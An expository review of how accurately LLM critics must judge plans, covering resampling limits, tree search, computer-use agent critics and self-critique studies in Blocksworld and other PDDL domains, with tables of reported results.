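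A critic's approval multiplies the odds that a plan is right by $a/f$, where $a$ is the share of right plans it accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong plans it accepts. For this critic, the ratio is 4.9. For 90 percent of accepted plans to be right, the odds after approval must reach 9 to 1. On the easier tasks, the odds before checking are 2 to 3, so the critic could accept at most 7 percent of wrong plans. On the harder tasks, they are 1 to 19, and the limit is about 0.6 percent. Reducing false rejections would hardly help, because accepting every right plan would only raise the ratio from 4.9 to 5.

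### The limit on repeated sampling

A simple way to spend more computation on a task is to keep generating plans until the critic accepts one. If the attempts are independent, a plan accepted on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. More attempts raise the chance that the critic accepts a plan, but on the harder tasks above, 79 percent of accepted plans would still be wrong.

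*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on short programming problems. The critic was the set of tests supplied with each problem, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests. The task in one problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off their decimals, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

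For one of their two problem sets, they collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model and used them to estimate how accurate the model would be with unlimited attempts. This estimate was lower for weaker models. Some could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because even their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the problems less well. The precision formula gives a simpler reason. A weaker model has a lower $p$, so a larger share of its accepted answers would be wrong even if the tests caught every model's errors equally often. Stroebl and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that a strong generator's errors are harder to catch, meaning that the critic accepts a larger share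 of its wrong answers (a higher $f$). A strong generator can still have fewer errors among its accepted answers, because it makes fewer errors overall.

A wrong program that passes its tests can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a model one point for a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a negative score for a wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even though making more attempts lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

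It may seem odd that later attempts are worse if every attempt is independent. The reason is that problems differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a simple calculation. It gets 87 percent of its programs right on easy problems, which make up 58 percent of the total, and 13 percent right on the rest. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers give the following results for each attempt, assuming the tests rejected all earlier ones:

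| Attempt | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance that a program accepted now is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% |

The tests accept a program for most easy problems on the first attempt, so a problem that still has no accepted program is probably hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. With one attempt at each of 100 problems, it returns about 56 right programs, 11 wrong ones and nothing for the other 33. With unlimited attempts it returns 72 right and 28 wrong, so the extra attempts add slightly more wrong programs than right ones.

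For some models, such as the Code Llama family, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The best number of attempts therefore has to be measured for each model. The limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any critic that sometimes accepts wrong plans, but not to a proof checker that never does.

A planner can also require two critics to accept a plan. If two critics like the one above made independent errors, the share of accepted plans that are right would rise from 21 to 56 percent on the harder tasks. The improvement is smaller if the critics tend to miss the same flaws.

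### Simulating a critic with a known error rate

Repeated sampling uses the critic only to accept or reject finished plans. In iterative correction and tree search, the critic's scores also influence what the generator writes next. Chen and colleagues compared these two methods with re-ranking to find out how accurate the critic must be for each to help.

The generator was always CodeLlama-13B. In one task, it turned questions into database queries, using 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from a harder one, Bird. In the other, it wrote short Python programs to solve 500 school math problems from GSM8K. For tree search, a step was one clause of a query or one line of a program.

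Chen and colleagues first replaced the critic with a simulation that had access to the right answers. For each program, it computed a true score $s$ between 0 and 1, then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. In math, where a program is either right or wrong, this critic accepts right programs at a rate of $a = \tau$ and wrong ones at a rate of $f = 1-\tau$. The ratio $a/f$ is therefore 4 at $\tau = 0.8$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$.

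Re-ranking improved steadily as the critic got more accurate. On the database questions, re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search all needed an accuracy setting of about 0.8 to beat *greedy generation*, in which the model writes one program by always picking the most likely next token. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the critic was perfect. Tree search did worse than the other two methods at settings of 0.8 and below, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them.

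One likely reason is that re-ranking relies on the critic for a single choice, while tree search relies on it at every step. Tree search also gives each new step the score of its highest-scoring completion. Suppose a step is a dead end and the generator completes it in five ways, all wrong. A critic that inverts one score in ten will give at least one of them a high score 41 percent of the time, and a critic that inverts one in five will do so 67 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with real critics. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

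The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a perfect critic:

| | Greedy generation, no critic | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | 16.0 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 (on 100 of the problems) |

Most of the improvement came from re-ranking. Neither the further gains in math nor tree search's gain on Bird was statistically significant. Even a perfect critic can fail to guide tree search at first, because it scores every step 0 until the search finds a program that is at least partly right.

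Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods in the simulations. With CodeLlama-13B as the critic on Bird, it took 296 seconds per question, compared with 76 for iterative correction and 17 for re-ranking.

### Real critics in the same experiment

Chen and colleagues then measured how often real models gave a right program a higher score than a wrong one, using the probability of "Yes" as the score:

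| Critic | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the result of running each program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

The last row shows how much a critic can gain from information that the generator didn't have. Chen and colleagues looked at 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, and in half of them the query it ranked higher couldn't run. They set the score of queries that couldn't run to zero and gave the critic the output of the others.

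All of these models date from 2023, and much better ones have since replaced them, so the table is weak evidence of what current models can do.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the results of running the queries, its accuracy as a critic reached 90 percent on Spider, about the level at which tree search had started to do better in the simulation. But with this critic, tree search solved 66 percent of the Spider questions and re-ranking solved 67 percent. Neither tree search nor iterative correction significantly beat re-ranking with any of the real critics in these tests. GPT-4-Turbo might have been a better critic in math, but Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive for the full planning tests.

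The simulation probably overstated how well tree search works, because the simulated critic's errors were random. A real critic that overrates one program is likely to overrate similar ones for the same reason, and a longer search has more chances to find a program the critic overrates. For example, even with the best critic, iterative correction failed on 37 Spider questions where re-ranking succeeded. In 15 of them, iterative correction found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

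The more often a method relies on the critic, the more accurate the critic must be. This finding should still hold for newer models, because Chen and colleagues set the simulated critic's error rate themselves. The 0.9 figure is less general because it comes from one weak generator and one version of tree search. By the precision formula, the accuracy needed should rise as correct plans get rarer.

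### Where tree search is used now

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, an August 2026 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, similarly recommends tree search mainly where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. Papers in these areas often report gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy generation. The gains are usually marginal for open-ended writing with no way to check correctness.

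They also list cases where search is a poor choice. If the critic's scores have little to do with correctness, more search can make the results worse. On short or easy problems, most of the extra computation is wasted. And if checking uses most of the available computation, little is left for exploring alternatives. In these cases, they often prefer to re-rank a few answers or take a majority vote among them.

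Their advice on scoring partial plans fits the dead-end example above. Taking the best score among the completions suits tasks with a dependable pass-or-fail check, such as running tests on code. When scores are noisy, averaging is more stable because one inflated score has less effect.

The reported gains are weaker evidence for tree search than they appear, because tree search uses far more computation than greedy generation. A fairer comparison would give re-ranking the same budget. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make papers hard to compare, and propose that researchers report the computation used for generating, scoring and checking separately. They still name the amount of computation and the quality of the critic as the two main obstacles, and still cite Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiments on the harm done by weak critics.

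### Critics for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent often can't search the way a program solving a math problem can, because it may be unable to undo an action such as sending a message. Small error rates also compound over many steps. An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right and never recovers from a mistake will complete only about 36 percent of 20-step tasks.

A critic can judge each action before the agent carries it out, which may prevent damage, or afterwards, when the result is visible. Either kind of critic needs examples of wrong actions for training.

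Wu and colleagues trained OS-Oracle, a critic that judges actions before they are carried out, on 160,000 correct actions and about 150,000 altered ones. The altered actions imitate four common failures: overlooking what is on the screen (for instance, typing before clicking on the text field), not going back after reaching the wrong page, stopping too early or too late, and clicking on the wrong element. In a smaller comparison, training on these examples raised a model's accuracy as a critic from 58.3 to 60.0 percent. Training instead on actions that GPT-4o had marked as wrong lowered it to 55.4 percent, probably because many of the marks were mistaken.

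In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial mistakes don't resemble those of real agents. They ran two versions of the agent UI-TARS on recorded phone tasks and labeled each action by comparing it with the recorded one. A click counted as right if it landed close enough to the recorded click. This gave about 270,000 examples. They trained a critic on them, used it to choose the agents' actions, and added about 80,000 examples from those runs to train a second critic. In use, the agent proposes eight actions at each step and the critic picks the one it rates most likely to be right. Each step takes about 3.3 seconds, compared with 1.0 for the agent alone.

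Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, describes a critic that judges actions afterwards by comparing the screenshots before and after. Suppose an agent means to click "Order" but hits "Share". The screen then shows an unexpected pop-up, which the critic should notice. A neural network divides each screenshot into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. Subtracting the earlier description from the later one gives a difference $\Delta_i$ for patch $i$, and the critic combines the differences with weights

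$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert/\beta}},$$

so the patches that changed most count most. The number $\beta$, which the critic learns, controls how strongly it focuses on them. The critic then considers the change together with the action and the task.

Its roughly 202,000 training examples needed no new human labels. Steps from successful runs count as right. The wrong examples include steps with the action or the later screenshot replaced, steps that changed nothing, and steps from failed runs after the run seems to have gone wrong. Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, since a successful run can contain useless steps.

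| Critic | When it judges | Accuracy as a critic | An agent's success rate, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Oracle, Wu and colleagues | Before | 68.0% of verdicts right | 29.2% → 31.0% of tasks on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks |
| GAIA, Wang and colleagues | Before | 83.2% of verdicts right, then 83.6% in the second round | 32.9% → 50.2% of *steps* on GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded phone tasks |
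| VisCritic, Qian | After | 87.1% of accepted actions successful; 83.4% of successful actions accepted | 24.6% → 29.8% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't show which critic is best. Wu and colleagues used 738 actions that people had labeled by hand. GPT-5 scored 68.2 percent on the same actions, so judging a single click was hard even for a much larger model. Qian's figure of 87.1 percent is a precision, which depends on what share of the tested actions succeeded. If 50 percent succeeded, the critic accepted about 12 percent of the failed actions, but if 80 percent succeeded, it accepted about half of the failed actions.

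OS-Oracle improved task success on OSWorld by only 1.8 points, or about seven of the 369 tasks, which could easily be chance. The precision formula would predict a larger gain. If an agent gets 80 percent of its actions right, and the critic is right 68 percent of the time about both right and wrong actions, about 89 percent of the accepted actions should be right, enough to triple the success rate on ten-step tasks. This assumes that the agent makes an independent attempt after each rejection. In practice, an agent that misunderstands the screen will probably repeat its mistake, and the critic may misunderstand the same screen. The agent's performance tended to fall when the critic was GPT-4o, which was right about 62 percent of the time in Wu and colleagues' test.

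GAIA's improvement looks much larger, but it was measured on single steps. Each step starts from the recorded screen, whatever the agent did before, and usually counts as right only if it matches the recorded action. In one case, the critic was marked wrong for preferring one way of going back to another, though both would have worked. Since the critic's training labels came from the same kind of comparison, some of the gain may come from learning which of several good actions the recordings tend to contain.

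The critic also helped most with the agents whose mistakes it had trained on. On GUI-Odyssey, the two UI-TARS agents gained 13.0 and 17.3 points, while three agents that had supplied no training data gained 3.1 to 4.6. A developer adding such a critic to a new agent should expect gains closer to the smaller ones.

VisCritic was tested on whole tasks on a live phone system, but Qian's AndroidWorld test had only 34 tasks, so the gain of 5.2 points is about two tasks. A text-based critic that judges actions before they are taken brought the same agent to 28.2 percent. VisCritic, which compares screenshots, scored only 1.6 points higher, a difference that Qian reports was not statistically significant. WebArena, a larger set of web tasks, provides better evidence for comparing screenshots. The agent rose there from 22.8 percent to 26.5 percent with the text-based critic and to 29.4 percent with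 VisCritic. VisCritic can still miss small changes, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, and animations or advertisements can mislead it.

Most of the agents in these tests are small open models, and stronger systems have since done far better on some of the same tasks. Qian cites one, Minitap, that completed every AndroidWorld task. Minitap divides each task into parts and runs programmed checks after each action. These checks work only for actions whose results a program can verify, for example by confirming that a field contains the right text.

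Critics that judge one action at a time also have trouble with mistakes that look harmless at first. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs on OSWorld and found that many errors became recognizable only several steps later. They then had agents take over failed runs, either right after the mistake or up to five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the stronger agents in the test, completed 55 percent of the tasks when it took over right after the mistake, but only 34 percent five steps later.

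Bu and colleagues use critics to build training data. Search is possible because they run the agents on virtual computers, where they can return to an earlier situation by restoring the starting state and repeating the actions up to that point. One critic judges whether a step fits a sensible plan, and another judges whether the agent carried it out correctly. Their judgments matched people's 88.7 and 90.6 percent of the time. Steps that fail either check are left out of the training data, so a false acceptance adds a bad example but doesn't damage anyone's files.

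## Language models checking their own plans in formal domains

Formal domains are useful for testing self-critique because the plan validator VAL can check whether each plan is valid, and so whether the model judged it correctly. Results since 2023 range from self-critique loops that made GPT-4 perform worse to one that brought Gemini 1.5 Pro within about two points of its score with VAL.

Two methods encouraged optimism about self-critique. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent writes down what went wrong in one attempt and reads its notes before the next. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) quote strong claims from both papers, including that self-reflection emerges in language models and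 lets them learn complex tasks in a handful of trials. They object that many tests of self-critique used tasks with no exact standard of correctness, and that another language model graded some of Self-Refine's results.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (October 2023), Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both did worse on school math and common-sense questions after reviewing, sometimes changing right answers to wrong ones. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues argue that planning is different because a planning task comes with explicit rules, so a model can check a plan against them one action at a time.

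### GPT-4's approvals in Blocksworld

In the same month, Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on 100 random Blocksworld tasks. For each task, they gave GPT-4 the rules in English and one solved example, and it generated a plan. They then used GPT-4 as a critic, giving it the rules, the task and the plan and asking for a verdict and comments. If the critic rejected the plan, its comments went back to the generator. The loop ended when the critic approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

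| Method | Tasks solved | Average number of plans per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 with self-critique | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4 with VAL as critic | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

Self-critique helped, though Valmeekam and colleagues note that having more attempts may explain part of the gain. They were mainly concerned with the critic's verdicts on the final plans. The critic approved 54 of the 55 valid plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so about 41 percent of the plans it approved were invalid.

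The figure of 38 in 45, or 84 percent, comes from a selected sample of plans, so it is not the critic's general false acceptance rate. It counts only final plans, and the loop stops at the first approval. When the critic catches a wrong plan, the generator writes another one, and the caught plan usually drops out of the count.

The averages in the table allow a rough correction. GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans in the self-critique loop, and the critic approved 92 and rejected 256. If nearly all the rejected plans were wrong, the critic approved 38 of about 290 wrong plans, or 13 percent. The true rate would be higher if the critic also rejected many valid plans.

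Even a rate of 13 percent does a lot of damage over many rounds. Suppose the generator never finds a valid plan for some task, and the critic approves each wrong plan with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance that it approves a wrong plan within 15 rounds is

$$1-(1-f)^{15},$$

which is 88 percent for $f = 0.13$. To keep this chance below 10 percent, the critic could approve at most 0.7 percent of wrong plans.

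### Four domains and a fixed sample

Stechly and colleagues extended the work to four domains, again with GPT-4: 100 hard Game of 24 puzzles, 100 small networks to color with as few colors as possible, Blocksworld, and its disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. The Blocksworld scores of 40 and 55 percent match those of Valmeekam and colleagues and probably come from the same runs, so they are not independent confirmation.

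The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the three feedback rows, an exact checker acted as the critic, and the rows differ in how much feedback it gave GPT-4. In the resampling rows, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no feedback, until the exact checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 reached the attempt limit.

| | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
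|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Feedback: only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Feedback: the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Feedback: all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 resamples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 resamples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains. To see why, Stechly and colleagues gave the critic a fixed set of answers in each domain, which avoids the selection problem:

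| | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph coloring | 72.4% | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.55% (64 of 345) | 15.48% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.09% (100 of 103) |

(The accuracy for Blocksworld doesn't fit the error counts beside it, which imply 82.4 percent.)

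In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 as critic rejected nearly every answer. A critic that rejected every coloring would have been right 76.4 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4 was. In a loop, these rejections cause correct answers to be lost. GPT-4 colored 16 networks correctly at the first attempt, but the critic usually rejected correct colorings, and later attempts tended to be worse. The critic also often reported errors that did not exist. When it checked 100 correct colorings, it claimed in 72 cases that two points of the same color were linked when they were not.

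In a separate test on the Game of 24, GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 83 to 96 percent of expressions that a program had corrupted or generated at random, but on only 71 percent of 100 expressions it had written itself, most of them presumably wrong. Testing a critic on artificial mistakes can therefore underestimate how often it misjudges its own work.

Resampling without feedback kept most of the gain from an exact checker. With 25 attempts, it beat every kind of feedback in three domains, and in Blocksworld it kept 32 points of the 47-point gain. Each attempt also takes less compute because the prompt doesn't grow with a history of failures. Choosing the most common of 15 answers without a checker gained almost nothing, so extra attempts helped only when there was a way to identify a correct answer.

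Resampling also explains much of the success of Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues' search method, which solved 74 percent of the same Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4 as its critic. Stechly and colleagues estimated that the search cost as much as 150 step-by-step attempts. GPT-4 solved 70 percent of the puzzles with 150 direct attempts and an exact checker.

Stechly and colleagues conclude from these results that the content of feedback matters little, but Blocksworld is a clear exception. GPT-4 solved 60 percent of the tasks there when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87 percent when it also identified the first error. The corresponding figures in the smaller test by Valmeekam and colleagues, with 50 tasks per condition, were 74 and 86 percent.

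In Blocksworld, GPT-4's bad comments may have hurt self-critique more than its bad verdicts did. A loop with perfect verdicts but no details solved only 5 percentage points more problems than the loop with GPT-4's own verdicts and comments. Adding accurate details raised the score another 27 points. GPT-4's own comments often misstated whether an action's preconditions held.

### Step-by-step checking with GPT-4

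Giving a verdict without written reasoning is hard, so Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 reason step by step before each verdict. In the Game of 24, its accuracy as a critic rose to 98.8 percent, and the loop solved 32 percent of the puzzles instead of 3. The solve rate was still 6 percentage points lower than with the exact checker, and each check took 17 times as much output.

In Blocksworld, step-by-step reasoning cut the critic's false acceptance rate from 18.6 to 7.6 percent but raised its false rejection rate from 15.5 to 23.9 percent. The loop solved 53 percent of the tasks, down from 55 percent, partly because a critic that approves 7.6 percent of wrong plans still has a 69 percent chance of approving at least one within 15 rounds.

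In graph coloring, GPT-4 still rejected 60 percent of correct colorings after reasoning, and the self-critique loop solved none of the tasks. By early 2025, the evidence against self-critique in formal domains looked fairly strong, though it came from one 2023 model.

### Writing out the state after every action

In December 2025, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results. Their main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a version from October 2024. The loop works as follows:

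1. The model reads the rules, 16 solved examples and the new task, all in PDDL, and writes a plan.
2. The same model reads the rules, the task and the plan, and checks the plan.
3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and the critique join the prompt for the next plan, for up to ten rounds of critique.

The checking prompt requires the model to copy each action's preconditions from the rules, verify that they hold, apply the action and write down the resulting state. The model must not skip any action and must end with one of three fixed verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. VAL follows the same procedure.

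Bohnet and colleagues give an example with five numbered blocks. At the start, block 5 is on block 2, 2 is on 1, 1 is on 4, and 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5 and 1 on 4. At step 9, the first plan tries to pick up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it. When the model checks the plan, it finds this error but also reports a false one, that block 2 isn't on the table.

The next two plans break other rules, and the model catches both. It then approves a valid fourth plan, which ends by needlessly lifting block 1 off block 4 and putting it back. While checking this plan, the model writes one state that lists block 3 as both clear and not clear. The verdict is still right because no later step depends on whether block 3 is clear.

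The results below are percentages of tasks solved. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-grid, a robot has to find its way through rooms with keys. The last column is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL's feedback.

| Tasks | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 86% |
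| The same, with five votes on each plan | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
| Mini-grid, harder tasks | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

Self-critique came close to VAL on the easier tasks but achieved a smaller share of the possible gain on the harder ones. One would expect this if each additional action or object gives the model another chance to write down a wrong fact. The loop also needs a capable model. With a simpler checking prompt, without example checks or votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0 to 89.5 percent on the smaller Blocksworld tasks and GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2. The open model Gemma 2 27B gained nothing on Blocksworld.

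Tests on nine other domains, with 21 tasks each, gave larger but less reliable gains. In a satellite domain, the score rose from 4.7 to 91.4 percent. In a movie domain, it rose from 3.8 to 100 percent, but an earlier study had already reached 100 percent there using only step-by-step reasoning. A gain that large probably reflects a poor first prompt as well as good criticism.

### Why the studies disagree

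The best evidence comes from an experiment by Bohnet and colleagues that changed only the checking prompt. They used 1,000 Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 7 blocks, and Gemini's first plans were right about 56 percent of the time in every condition. In the last three rows, each condition keeps the removals from the row above and adds another.

| Checking prompt | Solved after up to ten critiques | Model calls |
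|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, eight example checks, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Full instructions, eight example checks | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| Full instructions, no example checks | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules of the domain | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three steps for each action | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the shortest prompt, self-critique barely helped, even though that prompt still asked the model to reason step by step. Three removals from the prompt together lowered performance by 22 points, from 79.5 to 57.5 percent. The largest single drop, 10 points, came from removing the instruction to look up the preconditions, verify them and write the next state.

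The shortest prompt seems to have failed because the critic approved plans too soon, the same failure that Valmeekam and colleagues saw in GPT-4. Each round takes one call for the plan and one for the check, so the number of calls works out to about 1.7 plans per task with the shortest prompt and about 3 with the full instructions. Even with the full instructions and eight examples, false acceptances were the most common error and false rejections were rare.

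Voting reduced the remaining errors. Two votes did almost as well as five, at 84.5 percent. Bohnet and colleagues count a tie as a rejection, so with two votes a plan passes only if both are approvals, which makes the critic stricter.

The two research groups' main experiments differ in more than the checking prompt:

| | Stechly and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 from June 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro from October 2024 |
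| Solved examples in the planning prompt | 1 | 16 |
| Language of the tasks | English | PDDL |
| Example checks for the critic | none | up to 8 |
| Verdicts on each plan | 1 | up to 5 |

Bohnet and colleagues separated some of these factors by running Gemini with one solved example and the self-critique prompts from Stechly and colleagues:

| Language of the tasks | Critic reasons step by step | One attempt | With self-critique |
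|---|---|---|---|
| English | no | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | yes | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | no | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | yes | 39.2% | 65.0% |

The newer model gained almost nothing when tasks were in English and verdicts were immediate, so the change of model alone can't explain the disagreement. Step-by-step reasoning helped in both languages, but far more in PDDL. This may be because PDDL lists the preconditions in a form the critic can copy, while in English the critic has to work out which sentence applies.

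The prompt alone isn't a full explanation either, since step-by-step checking didn't improve GPT-4's Blocksworld loop. Most likely, self-critique works in these domains when the model is strong enough to track the state and the prompt makes it do so. The 2023 results fairly described GPT-4 under the conditions tested, but they don't show that language models in general can't check their own plans.

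### When the generator is the limit

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its actions and predicates renamed, so that "put down" becomes "succumb" and "the hand holds X" becomes "pain X". Gemini solved 22.3 percent of these tasks at the first attempt and 37.8 percent with self-critique and five votes. With the plan validator VAL as the critic, it solved 37.3 percent, which is within the margin of error of the self-critique result. More accurate verdicts would therefore have added little, because Gemini rarely produced a valid plan for the remaining tasks in the rounds it had.

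This differs from GPT-4's failure in the same domain, where the critic rejected 97 percent of valid plans. But GPT-4 also generated plans poorly there, solving at most 14 percent of the tasks even with an exact checker.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested how unfamiliar names affect plan generation by gradually renaming the facts in Blocksworld while keeping every rule and every shortest plan the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the usual names to 40.0 percent with all names replaced. The model never refused a task, but more of its plans were malformed or contained impossible actions. This fits the objection that language models rely partly on approximate retrieval.

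### Training a model to track the state

If writing out each state helps a critic, a model might also do it while planning. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with a method called PDDL-INSTRUCT. In the first phase, a model learns from correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each action is or isn't possible. The errors in the incorrect plans include unmet preconditions, wrongly applied effects and unreached goals.

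In the second phase, the model writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions, and VAL checks every transition. The first stage of training then uses VAL's feedback on single transitions to improve the model's reasoning, and the second uses VAL's check of the whole plan to improve the final result. This cycle repeats up to 15 times.

At test time, the trained model writes one plan for each task, and VAL only marks it. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on 100 tasks per domain, for training with detailed feedback and with bare "valid" or "invalid" feedback:

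| Model and domain | Before training | First phase only | Both phases, bare feedback | Both phases, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B, Logistics | 11 | 23 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 6 | 27 | 69 | 78 |

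Detailed feedback was better in every row, and the difference was largest in Mystery Blocksworld, at 15 points for both models. Details about individual errors helped in training, as they did in GPT-4's Blocksworld loop with an exact checker.

Verma and colleagues describe their method as building verification skills, but their results measure how often the trained models produce valid plans. They don't report how often the models correctly judge a given plan, and they list self-verification as future work. A developer who used the Llama model without VAL would get a wrong plan for 6 percent of the Blocksworld tasks and 36 percent of the disguised ones, with nothing to show which plans were wrong.

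Correcting single steps can also help without training the model's weights. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 plan routes between two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid. In each of 60 practice plans, a program found the first step that broke a rule, such as moving through a wall, and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. With these corrections, 89 percent of the model's routes on new tasks reached the goal without breaking a rule.

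Five rounds of Self-Refine reached 44 percent on the same grid, about the same as the 45 percent from a majority vote among five answers. Most failures again involved broken rules. Kumar and Cohen suspect that the model doesn't consistently apply the facts in its prompt, in which case it would often repeat the same mistake when asked to review its plan.

### Who decides that a plan is fixed

Self-critique is harder to evaluate outside PDDL, where the critic's own verdict may decide whether it succeeded. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tests a loop on TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out by steering an agent. The recorded action sequences contain mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. A judge model marks actions to remove and missing steps, and a planner model makes the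 changes. The loop ends when the judge flags no more problems, or after five rounds.

Hariharan and colleagues report that 96.5 percent of the sequences converged within three rounds, and their poster with the same title says that 96.5 percent of plans were "fixed" by then. A sequence counted as converged when the judge raised no further objections. No simulator carried out the revised plans, so the figure measures how quickly the judge stopped raising objections, and it would be 100 percent in the first round if the judge never raised any.

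They also give a mathematical argument for convergence. They assume that a round of revision never increases the expected number of errors, and infer that this number shrinks by a constant factor each time. This doesn't follow, because the assumption also allows the number to stay the same forever.

Better evidence comes from human labels on 1,408 actions. The table shows what share of the labeled errors each judge caught and what share of its objections were justified. The ranges cover pairings with four planner models.

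| Judge | Errors caught in one pass | Justified objections in one pass | Errors caught in the loop | Justified objections in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Program with fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

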